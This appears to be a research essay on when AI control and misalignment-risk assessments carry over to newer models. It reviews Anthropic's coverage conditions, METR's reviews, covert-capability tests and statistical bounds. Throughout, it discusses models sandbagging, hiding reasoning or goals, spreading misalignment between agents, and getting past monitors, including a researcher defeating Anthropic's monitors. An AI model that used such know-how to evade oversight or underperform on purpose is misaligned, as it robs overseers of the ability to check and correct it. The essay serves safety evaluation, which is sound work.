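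Ordinary use provides evidence too, since a model can't dismiss all its real work as a test. But it shows only the abilities the model uses, and a patient model might never use the dangerous ones. Outside opinion on whether models can hide their reasoning or goals is divided or changing. In 2025, METR mostly agreed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. According to the 2026 overview that describes Muse Spark, reviewers rated their agreement with a similar claim, that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals, as "Uncertain".

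Developers could test this more directly by training some models to sandbag the covert-capability tests and asking evaluators to find them without being told which they are. If the evaluators caught nine in ten and never accused an honest model, a clean result would cut the chance of a skilled sandbagger in the example from about 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. The planted models would have to resemble the ones developers fear. METR criticised earlier exercises of this kind because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, which made the auditors' success unsurprising. In a later exercise, Anthropic audited a model trained to introduce flaws into code only under particular conditions, and the audit missed the behaviour.

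## How developers have extended a result to new models

Developers keep releasing models while these questions remain open, so they have had to decide which models an existing assessment covers. Anthropic has published several such decisions. They only partly test the argument from capability ceilings, because Anthropic relies both on evidence that its models lack certain skills and on evidence that they behave well, whereas a control evaluation assumes they behave badly. The decisions are still useful because they show which changes in a model made Anthropic unwilling to carry a result over.

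### Anthropic's conditions for later models

Anthropic structured its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 so that the analysis could apply to later models. It listed thirteen claims that had to stay true, each with examples of what would cast doubt on it.

| What has to stay true | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has assessed the alignment and related capabilities of every widely deployed model | A newly fine-tuned model goes into broad use, including inside the company |
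| Anthropic knows of no further coherent misaligned goals that could substantially raise the risk | A new assessment produces concerning findings |
| The alignment audit can find dangerous goals in models up to Opus 4's level | A study shows that such a model could get past every audit method and still do the harm; a capability assessment suggests that deception could defeat the audit; or an audited model attempts something egregious |
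| The capability tests can detect skills, such as deception, that would undermine the audit | A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any sabotage test, and the gain looks genuine |
| The model has no new capabilities that call the audit into question | Reasoning improves on Opus 4 by at least three months of early-2025 frontier progress, or a model that rivals Opus 4 does dramatically more of its reasoning outside readable text |
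| The model is not dramatically less capable than its scale and training suggest | Its skill at risky tasks peaks early in fine-tuning, then slowly declines for no clear reason |
| Many forms of monitoring show what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff can see its behaviour in a setting where a listed danger clearly applies |
| People take part in all critical safety and security research | Models do nearly all the important work in one area, and no expert routinely reviews it closely enough |
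| Ordinary security makes backdoors (hidden ways into software) hard to insert and use | A model that isn't substantially more capable inserts an effective one, even on instruction |
| Ordinary security makes model weights hard to steal | A model that isn't substantially more capable gets weights or similar data out |
| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible reports show any language model in such a role in a government that uses Claude |
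| No other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Credible information shows that one does, and Anthropic can't or doesn't prevent it |
| Progress is gradual | A new model has at least 5 times the reinforcement-learning episodes of the last deployed model the report covers, or gains equal to a fivefold increase in pretraining compute |

Each of these events calls for investigation but doesn't automatically end coverage. For a new model, repeating part of the audit could be enough if the findings were no more worrying than those for Opus 4. Anthropic exempted updates that used less than 5 percent of the original fine-tuning compute if it didn't expect them to change the model's alignment.

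Six of the thirteen claims, from monitoring to other developers' use of Claude, are about the deployment, which must stay the same under premise 5. The two claims about backdoors and weights use the ranking of attackers in reverse. If a model can steal weights, a covered model that is at least as strong probably can too.

The rule closest to a capability ceiling requires a model to fail at least half as often as Opus 4, which is a very loose limit. On SHADE-Arena, Opus 4 failed every time when the monitor could read its reasoning, so a model would break the rule only by succeeding undetected in more than 50 percent of runs. In April 2026, Anthropic called a rise in undetected success to about 3.8 percent on that test notable, although a stronger monitor was by then reading the transcripts. The limit on reasoning would probably exclude a dangerous model first, but it is a limit on general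 ability, which is not a reliable guide to covert ability.

Another weakness of the last claim is that it compares each model only with the previous one. If each of the three models after Opus 4 were trained on 4 times as many episodes as the one before, the third would be trained on 64 times as many as Opus 4, though no step would reach the fivefold limit. The limit on reasoning avoids this problem because Anthropic measures it from Opus 4.

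### Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5

By the time Anthropic finalised the pilot report, it had three newer models to test the conditions on. It decided that the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 a lightweight audit using an automated investigator, a published set of tests for misaligned behaviour, and SHADE-Arena. It found no major new reason for concern and no increase in ability on SHADE-Arena. Opus 4.1 was moderately better than Opus 4 at agentic work in general, but its method of extended reasoning was much the same, and Anthropic had built it in a way that should have left its behaviour largely unchanged. For five of the six claims about deployment, Anthropic said only that the release changed nothing.

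Anthropic ran three sabotage tests on Opus 4 but names only one of them, SHADE-Arena, in its account of Opus 4.1. It therefore had a new score for one covert skill and inferred the others from the similarity of the two models. This seems reasonable for a small update, but it would be a poor precedent for larger ones because models can rank differently on different covert skills.

Anthropic said it left out the other two models because Sonnet 4.5 had additional capabilities and both models showed more evaluation awareness than Opus 4. It thought the pilot report would need at least minor revisions to cover them.

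Haiku 4.5 is the more informative exclusion because Anthropic did not cite greater capability as a reason, so a rule based only on capability might well have extended the result to it. Anthropic's concern was that both excluded models had become better at recognising tests, which made good results from the same tests weaker evidence. The exclusion did not depend on worse behaviour. Anthropic thought the training of both models was progress on alignment, and it had moved away from the kind of training pressure that might have taught earlier models to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The written conditions helped, but none of the examples in the table mentions evaluation awareness, so someone had to notice it independently. Anthropic noticed it in these models only during the later stages of the outside review.

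### METR's verdict on the pilot

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low, that the report covered Opus 4.1, and that the risk would be low for any other model within the report's scope. It found Anthropic's reasoning on the last two points sufficient.

METR complained that Anthropic hadn't said how complex a task must be before Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning. It rated the issue minor, meaning very unlikely to change the conclusion about Opus 4, but the omission matters more for later models. A successor might be able to hide its reasoning on tasks that take a person twenty minutes but not on tasks that take a day. Nobody could tell whether Anthropic's claim still held for that successor unless the claim specified a task length.

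METR's agreement about Opus 4.1 also depended on information that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, and an estimate of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor. Effective compute is the computation a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. METR thought these redactions were appropriate and said no others mattered to its assessment. It couldn't verify the compute estimates directly. An outside company relying on the claim of gradual progress would therefore have to trust Anthropic's figures and METR's interpretation of them.

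Test scores would not have shown everything METR needed to know, so it asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. They included that the model had no surprising new feature, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies, and that it did not do an unusually large amount of computation between visible tokens. It also asked whether earlier checkpoints had underperformed on purpose. METR had given OpenAI a similar checklist when it evaluated GPT-5. Such questions are a practical way to look for the unlisted factors that could make premise 2 false, but they depend on honest and well-informed answers. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It managed to interview only one, and found no substantial inconsistency.

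### One report for all of a company's models

In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that considered every model the company ran, including those used only internally. It concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most. The following month, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined a separate document on Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

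The February report gives separate alignment assessments for two variants, a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and a government version of Sonnet 4.5. A control result for the original Opus 4.6 should extend to the reduced-refusal version after a quick check of that version's scores, because a model that refuses less is probably about as good at evading safeguards as the original. But alignment evidence that the original rarely misbehaves does not extend at all, because reduced refusals are a change in behaviour.

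The same report comes closer to the idea of a capability ceiling when it covers chemical and biological weapons, where the danger is a person misusing the model. Anthropic had two levels of protection and chose the most capable model under each, Claude Opus 4.6 for the stricter level and Claude Sonnet 4 for the basic one. If the safeguards at one level are adequate for the strongest model at that level, they should be adequate for the weaker ones.

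This argument is easier to defend here than for covert skills, because the attacker is always a person and the model mainly supplies knowledge and help. But it holds only if the most generally capable model is also the most helpful to such an attacker, which evaluators would need to check.

### Why the Mythos Preview assessment doesn't simply carry over

Anthropic wrote that its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", repeating a warning from 2025. The assessment has no list of conditions like the one in the pilot, and Anthropic said it would probably redo the analysis for any training run that could plausibly change the result. This is because much of the evidence concerns how well the model behaves, which even a small change in fine-tuning can alter.

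Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting serious sabotage, and an attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. The model's successor is no better at evading safeguards, but a change in fine-tuning has raised the chance of an attempt to 1 in 50. The overall risk is now 1 in 500, twenty times higher, even though the successor falls below every capability ceiling.

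A control result avoids this problem by assuming that the attempt happens. But it supports only the 1 in 10 figure, and no developer would accept a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe. To rely on control alone, the developer would need safeguards that made this second number tolerable by itself. Anthropic didn't claim to have such safeguards, and it rated its monitoring as only a weak mitigating factor for several of the dangers it considered.

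The chance that a model attempts something harmful can fall while the chance that an attempt succeeds rises. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released, for example, but concluded that it posed more risk than any earlier model because it was so much more capable. If the chance of an attempt halved and the chance of success tripled, the overall risk would rise by half.

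The assessment also applied only to a limited deployment. Only a small set of outside customers had access to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left out all dangers from outside use. It analysed six routes to harm, compared with nine in the pilot. A later model with the same abilities and behaviour would still have needed a wider analysis before general release.

Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes during the model's development. It didn't think these errors created significant danger at this level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. That is another reason not to extend the result to a more capable model, and it would not show up in any of the new model's scores.

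### Opus 5 and the comparison with Fable 5

Anthropic made a shorter argument in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It considered the lack of new alignment concerns, how the model's overall capability compared with Fable 5's, and the covert capabilities it had observed.

The comparison with Fable 5 resembles the "relative capability assessment" that developers already use for biology. It saves a lot of work, and it is probably right about harms that require long, difficult projects, where general ability matters a lot. For harms that depend on getting past a monitor, the argument has to rest on the observed covert capabilities. Anthropic was right to include both kinds of evidence. To treat Opus 5 as covered, a reader would need its score for each covert skill alongside the score of the model that set the ceiling.

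### Two models that neither cover each other

The August 2026 Risk Report concentrates on Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others, so neither could stand in for the other and Anthropic had to consider both. The report's misalignment section covers all remaining models in about a page.

Anthropic organised that part of the report as eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to the April assessment, a model that can't keep secrets would probably reveal a misaligned goal during the alignment audit, so a clean audit is good evidence that it has no such goal. It would also struggle to carry out a complicated harmful task without alerting the monitors. Weak covert capabilities therefore support the argument both that models probably won't attempt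 serious harm and that people would probably catch them if they did.

The third claim in the August report is that severe misalignment which appears in most situations, and which nobody has discovered, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it in four ways:

- experience with earlier models
- experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training that the covered models received
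- the alignment assessment

The first and last of these four depend on models being bad at hiding. Neither years of harmless use nor a clean audit would mean much if the models could conceal a harmful goal. Suppose each of the four independently made such misalignment five times less likely. Together they would reduce the odds by a factor of 625. If tests had missed covert skill for several generations of models, only the other two would remain, and the factor would fall to 25. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

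Some evidence for the first claim comes from outside the tests. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records, and concludes that current models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from people. In a case at OpenAI that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours. These incidents were real, so the models had less reason to fail on purpose than they would in a test. But the evidence is one-sided, because it excludes any incident that a model hid successfully.

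### Why the rating rose

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post about the report from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The misconfigured cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain of its assessment, but they were not evidence that models had become better at hiding. A result can therefore weaken for models it already covers, even if their scores have not changed.

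*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes that the assessment for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon got worse in retrospect, after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter). This is the same difficulty as the misconfigured tests. During the gap, the safeguards in use were weaker than the documented ones, and anyone who extended a result then would have been relying on the documented ones.

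### What METR found in October and November

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's October review of the August report's treatment of misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that they questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing and that METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

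A reviewer can agree that a risk is low without accepting the developer's argument for that conclusion, perhaps because several weak arguments support it. The developer's argument matters more when someone plans to reuse it for a new model, since it may fail for that model even if the risk is still low.

METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the danger that AI will speed up research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) draws on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

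This disagreement is about research ability, not covert skill, but a similar one could easily arise over a capability ceiling. Anthropic and METR assessed the same models with much of the same evidence, yet couldn't agree that the models were below a threshold Anthropic itself had set. Part of the trouble is that tests stop being hard enough as models improve. When METR tested Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR could say that the improvement was roughly in line with the trend, but such an improvement can still take a model past a fixed threshold.

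### Stating risk as a change

In November 2026, Anthropic described the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5.2 in its system card as a change from the earlier Risk Report. The long report sets out the whole argument every few months and the card for each new model covers what is different, which is a sensible way to divide the work.

The method depends on the starting point still being sound, and small changes add up. If five models in a row each raised the risk by 20 percent, the fifth would pose about 2.5 times the original risk, although there would be no large increase in any single card. Comparing every model with the original assessment would avoid this. It would also show when the original had become too old to be useful, because the list of differences would keep growing.

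A change in overall risk also doesn't show whether a control result extends to a new model. Two models could have the same overall risk if one is better behaved but also better at hiding than the other. Only the model that is worse at hiding might fall below the ceilings. The card would have to report changes in alignment and in each covert skill separately for readers to distinguish the two.

### Assessing companies at intervals

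METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed companies instead of single models, which reflects the danger better in one respect. A company may use a model internally for weeks before the public hears of it, and whether an attack succeeds depends on the permissions the company grants, its monitoring, and the number of copies it runs. An assessment of the company examines all of these together.

The disadvantage is that the result describes what was running between 16 February and 16 March 2026 instead of listing the models it covers. A stronger model could have arrived the next week. Anthropic planned to publish its own Risk Reports every three to six months, and by November two more flagship models had followed those in the August report. Periodic assessments therefore still need a rule for models that appear between them. METR has also continued to examine individual models, including Mythos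 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of METR's work comes very close to the argument from capability ceilings. METR (2026) reports that a researcher who stood in for a hostile model inside Anthropic defeated its monitors with modest effort. It also reports that current models would find this very hard, because monitoring of the researcher's private notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. METR is reassured because current models, unlike the researcher, apparently cannot plan such an attack without writing the plan down.

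The conclusion should hold for later models as long as they need to write out their plans where a monitor can read them. Tests of opaque reasoning roughly measure whether they need to. The conclusion may not hold for long. By September, Mythos 5.1 could complete many single harmful tasks with hardly any written reasoning, though defeating a company's monitoring may take much more planning.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

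Other developers have published less that resembles Anthropic's coverage decisions. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is its safety case for the Gemini 2.5 models, which extends to a model's immediate successors if they pass few enough of its tests of stealth and situational awareness. This rule is simpler than Anthropic's thirteen conditions and much easier for an outsider to apply. But it specifies less about the deployment, and Barrett and colleagues found that the case could not be applied to a customer's deployment without Google's oversight.

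Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* finds that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains substantially more evidence about loss of control, including evidence about monitoring, than xAI's card for Grok 4.1. Meta's report on Muse Spark does notably better than either, because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk. A developer needs such an assessment before it can extend a result to a new model. A list of test results can show that a new model scored lower than an old one, but not whether the old one was safe enough or which scores that judgement depended on.

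The comparison also points to a danger that most of these documents omit. Misalignment could start in one agent during use and spread to others, as reluctance did through the shared notebook. Anthropic discussed this danger in its April assessment. Redwood Research largely agreed with the analysis but found that none of the later sections on overall risk referred to it. How far misalignment spreads depends on how agents share information. Two companies could run the same model with the same scores, but only one might have a workspace where a single bad note reaches every agent.

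## Deciding whether a new model is covered

Anthropic decided case by case which later models an assessment covered. A developer that relies on capability ceilings could follow a fixed procedure instead. The one below is a new proposal, not any developer's published policy:

1. Check that the deployment and safeguards are the ones the evaluators tested, or are less favourable to an attacker.
2. Compare the new model's architecture and training with the stand-in's.
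3. Measure each covert capability and compare the result with its ceiling.
4. Test groups of copies at the sizes and in the mixtures the deployment will use.

If a model fails any step, the old result doesn't apply to it. The model may still be safe, but the developer needs a new control evaluation or a more restricted deployment before relying on the safeguards. Checking the steps in this order saves work, because the first two need few test runs and can make the others pointless. For example, a stealth score against last year's monitor is no use if the company has since replaced that monitor.

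The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has a similar rule for advanced models. A developer can skip parts of the usual assessment, including outside testing, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different route to harm, and it must score no higher than the older model on general or risk-specific capabilities. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

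The Code calls for a safety margin but doesn't specify how to calculate one. It also gives a developer six months to act if the older model loses its status as a safe reference. Six months would be too long for a control evaluation, because if the evaluation turned out to be flawed, every model it covered would be running behind safeguards that nobody had shown to work.

### Checking the deployment, architecture and training

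For the first step, the Code has a useful list of changes that can reopen an assessment, including further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. An increase in computing power is easy to miss because someone can raise a limit on reasoning without changing the model.

For the second step, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure that a developer can calculate before training begins. They adapted it from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It counts the steps in the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through readable text. For a transformer, the standard design for language models, this is roughly

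L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width raises this only to 7,200, but doubling the number of layers doubles it. If the model could instead pass its internal signals forward 1,000 times without writing anything readable, the depth would be about 6.9 million.

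Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and that even a doubling would equal years of growth under the current approach. It is therefore reasonable to run a new control evaluation when a model's depth reaches twice the stand-in's, at least where the safeguards depend on reading the model's reasoning.

A low depth doesn't establish that a model is covered, because the measure doesn't capture the effects of ordinary training, even training that makes a chain of thought unreadable. OpenAI says the depth of its Astra model is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, yet Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

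A high depth can also be a false alarm. Sheffield and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition, but they think the high figure for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a real, though modest, concern. An unusual design may not be a problem either. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*) believe that Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but they warn that different training could change this.

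The developer should also ask which models the new one learned from. A shallow model trained on the output of a much deeper one might learn skills it could not have developed alone. Sheffield and colleagues mention steganography as an especially worrying example.

### Comparing a score with its ceiling

Each ceiling needs a unit, and each has changes that invalidate it whatever the new model scores.

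| Capability | Kind of test | Form of the ceiling | Change that forces a new control evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Secret side tasks under the deployment's own monitor | Share of runs with undetected success | A weaker monitor, or permissions the stand-in lacked |
| Subtle sabotage | Deliberately poor work, mixed with honest work and read by a judge | Quality lost at a fixed rate of detection | New work whose quality the judge can't measure |
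| Steganography | Messages hidden in ordinary documents for a receiver to decode | Bits per document | New channels, or more documents than the limit |
| Opaque reasoning | Problems answered without written reasoning | Length of task solved half the time | Much greater depth, or training that rewarded hiding the reasoning |
| Coordination | Groups of copies with a secret aim | Share of group runs that succeed | Larger groups, new shared workspaces or new mixtures of models |

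Suppose the ceiling for stealth is undetected success in 5 percent of runs, and a new model succeeds undetected in 2 runs out of 100. A model with a true rate of 6.2 percent would have 2 or fewer such successes 1 time in 20. The developer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below 6.2 percent. Because that bound is above the ceiling, the model isn't covered.

In general, if a model succeeds k times in n independent runs, the upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of k or fewer successes is exactly 5 percent:

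Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

With no successes, this simplifies to p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact form of the 3/n rule.

| Undetected successes | Score | 95% upper bound | Covered under a 5% ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 2% | 6.2% | No |
| 8 in 400 | 2% | 3.6% | Yes |
| 0 in 41 | 0% | 7.0% | No |
| 0 in 300 | 0% | 1.0% | Yes |

The first two models have the same score, but only the one tested with more runs is covered. Small tests therefore mostly delay the developer. A model with a true rate of 2 percent has a 40 percent chance of passing a test of 100 runs and about a 94 percent chance of passing one of 400 runs.

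The stand-in needs the lower bound instead, because the ceiling must not exceed the stand-in's true skill. If the stand-in succeeded in 28 of 400 runs, its score is 7 percent, but the 95 percent lower bound is about 5 percent, so the ceiling should be 5 percent.

After seeing 2 successes in 100 runs, a developer may want to run 300 more and use the combined result. This is fine if it was planned in advance. Otherwise, someone could keep adding runs and stop as soon as the model happened to pass. A simple plan allows two looks at the results, with a 2.5 percent chance of error at each. The bound for 8 successes in 400 runs then rises to about 3.9 percent, and the model is still covered.

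These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but they often aren't, because a model that succeeds at a task once will probably succeed at it again. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective number, where m is the number of attempts at each task and ρ is the correlation between results within a task. With 40 tasks, ten attempts at each and a correlation of 0.3, 400 runs carry about as much information as 108 independent ones. The evidence on the model with 8 successes is then roughly what it was after 2 successes in 100 runs, so the model isn't covered. Kaur treats this correction as approximate and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the formal bound. Different tasks can also overlap. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* considers the stealth tests less independent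 than their number suggested.

Kaur also recommends a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The stand-in is the obvious choice. Suppose it originally succeeded in 28 of 400 runs, but in only 10 of 400 when evaluators retested it alongside the new model. The test has probably become harder, perhaps because the monitor or the prompts changed, so the new model's low score can't be compared with the old ceiling.

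In the fourth step, each run of the whole group counts as one trial, however many agents take part, because the agents influence one another. To show that a group succeeds less than 5 percent of the time, evaluators need at least 59 group runs without a success. With 45 agents in each group, that means 2,655 individual agent runs. This is expensive, so a developer may prefer to keep groups small or prevent the agents from communicating.

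### One model and many models

Suppose a model must pass four tests, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a model that is at or above the ceiling. The chance of wrongly covering the model is still at most 5 percent, not nearly 20 percent, because it has to pass every test. A model that is too good at steganography, for example, has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the steganography test, and having to pass the other three can only make the mistake less likely. This holds for any number of tests.

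Requiring a model to pass all four tests makes more safe models fail. A model with a 90 percent chance of passing each test has only a 66 percent chance of passing all four, if the results are independent. Running more trials per test is a better fix than relaxing the requirement. If one pass out of four were enough, a model above every ceiling would have a 19 percent chance of being covered.

Errors accumulate when a developer screens many models. If 20 models are each just above one ceiling and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Errors also accumulate when a developer tests 20 checkpoints of one model and deploys whichever passes.

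To keep the overall chance of error at 5 percent, the developer can divide it equally among the models, allowing 0.25 percent for each. A model with no successes then needs 117 runs instead of 59 to pass under a 5 percent ceiling. The model with 8 successes in 400 would still barely pass, with a bound of about 4.9 percent. A developer that doesn't know how many models it will screen can set a total chance of error for each year and assign part of it to each model as it arrives.

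Testing the new models more strictly doesn't help if the ceiling is wrong. If the stand-in's ceiling is too high by chance, that error affects every model compared with it. The stand-in's test should therefore be the largest.

### Leaving room for better elicitation

People often find better ways to use a model after its release, and these can raise its success rate. A bound of 3.6 percent under a 5 percent ceiling allows the rate to rise by a factor of about 1.4. If someone finds prompts that raise it by half, the bound becomes 5.4 percent and the evaluation no longer covers the model. A bound of 1 percent allows a fivefold rise.

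The developer can allow for this by choosing a margin before the test. With a margin of two, the new model's success rate has to be below 2.5 percent instead of 5 percent. Showing this takes at least 119 runs without a success. The model with 8 successes in 400 runs would no longer be covered.

A sensible margin would be larger than any improvement found after earlier models were tested. But a margin set as a multiple of a model's score is unreliable when that score is near zero. In one setting, a better prompt took Mythos 5 from almost no undetected successes to 9.2 percent, and no reasonable multiple of the earlier score would have allowed for that. For models that score close to zero, a developer should put more effort into elicitation before the test and rely less on a margin afterwards.

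Better prompts might also raise the stand-in's score, but that doesn't justify raising the ceiling, because the control evaluation measured how much harm the stand-in did with the prompts it had at the time.

### What cheap signals can and can't replace

Full tests of covert capabilities take a lot of work, so it would be convenient to use numbers that developers already have. General capability is fairly easy to measure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models between the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and a ranking based on users' votes.

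The correlation with a particular skill can be much weaker. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compares the same index with models' ability to predict the results of experiments. The correlation was 0.51 across ten models and 0.86 without Astra, which did worse than its general capability suggested. With only ten models, the 95 percent interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. A general index would wrongly clear a model that was as far from the trend as Astra but in the other direction, with more covert skill than its general score implies.

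Kimi K3 shows how large such gaps can be. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, it came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on a general index. But in a cyber assessment by CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and the UK AI Security Institute, it achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 0 of 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. Relying on the general index would have overestimated the danger from Kimi K3, which is the safer error. Even so, 0 of 41 would not be enough to pass under a 5 percent ceiling.

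The difference between models can also depend on task length. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK institute found open-weight models further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow cyber tasks. A stand-in and a new model that look equal on short tests of stealth may therefore differ over a day's work.

General capability is a better guide to what models can do than to whether they will act safely. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models as agents operating phones. Their general performance had a correlation of 0.91 with producing a relevant action at a risky moment, but when they did act, it had a correlation of only 0.24 with whether that action was safe. This is some reason to rely on a capability ceiling rather than a prediction of good behaviour, though the study tested phone operation and not covert skills.

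Training compute can be used to estimate the upper limit that a ceiling needs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the score that 98 percent of models with a given amount of pretraining compute would not exceed. This limit already allows for further training after pretraining. On four of the six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models held for newer ones to within about 2 percentage points, but on maths, newer models kept exceeding them. Covert work probably depends more on multi-step reasoning, as maths does, than on recall of facts, so an old limit could fail there too. The limit also leaves out the top 2 percent of models, so it gives little assurance about the strongest model at a given level of compute.

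Measures of task length support a stronger argument, because a model that can't finish a task openly can't finish it in secret either. Evaluators could ask a model to do the harmful side tasks in a sandbox, with no ordinary job and no monitor to avoid. If it makes an honest effort and fails in all 59 attempts, its rate of undetected success is also below 5 percent. This could clear a small, weak model without a full stealth test, but not a strong one, which would finish many of the tasks.

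A developer can settle the obvious cases with quick checks. If a new model is far ahead of the stand-in on every general measure, the developer can skip the comparison and plan a new control evaluation. If the model can't do the harmful tasks at all, it may need no further test of stealth. Models between these extremes need direct tests, and they will probably include most new releases from a leading developer.

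### Models from another developer

A company may want to apply a control result to a model that it didn't build. The EU Code takes a strict view of how much a developer must know about a reference model. It presumes enough knowledge only if the developer built the model or has everything a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters. Few companies would share that much with a competitor, but a capability ceiling can work with less:

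- the model's opaque serial depth, or a description of the architecture that would let someone calculate it
- whether training put pressure on the chain of thought, and which models supplied training data
- the number of successes and runs on each covert-capability test, with the monitor and prompts used
- notice of every update to the model

Developers can report the first item without revealing a secret architecture by giving depth as a multiple of a public model's, as Sheffield and colleagues suggest. The second resembles the recommendation in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that developers report how much of a model's reasoning is readable, whether training has made it harder to monitor, and whether the model can reason steganographically. The third would change current practice, though it sounds easy. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur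 found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without both numbers, nobody else can calculate a bound.

The company also has to know whether it will see the new model's reasoning. If the monitor in the control evaluation read the stand-in's full chain of thought, but the new model's supplier provides only a summary, the new deployment has a weaker safeguard than the one tested. The result then doesn't transfer, even if the model is below every ceiling. The company would need a result from an evaluation in which the monitor read only the stand-in's actions.

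An outside evaluator could help by examining what developers won't show each other. In its pilot with four companies, METR received raw chains of thought and a wide range of other private information. But each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To support a decision about coverage, the evaluator would have to publish at least a list of the items it received, so that readers could see if one was missing.

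The evaluator could also keep the test tasks private, since models might otherwise be trained on them. It would still have to search for good prompts for each model, and it should use a larger margin for another developer's model in case it doesn't find them.

### Downloadable weights and fine-tuning

A model with downloadable weights is in some ways easier to cover. The company can run every test itself, read all the reasoning the model writes and look at its internal signals. The model also stays the same until the company changes it, whereas the supplier of a hosted model can update it without notice. But the company may not know the model's history. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that a developer can release weights without disclosing the training data or how it built the model. Without that information, the company can't complete the second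 step of the procedure and should assume that training may have taught the model to hide its reasoning.

The main difficulty is that anyone can train the model further, which can greatly raise its capabilities. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon project that started from an open-weight base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and compares the result with two models that other teams had trained from the same base.

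| Benchmark | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 24.7 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |
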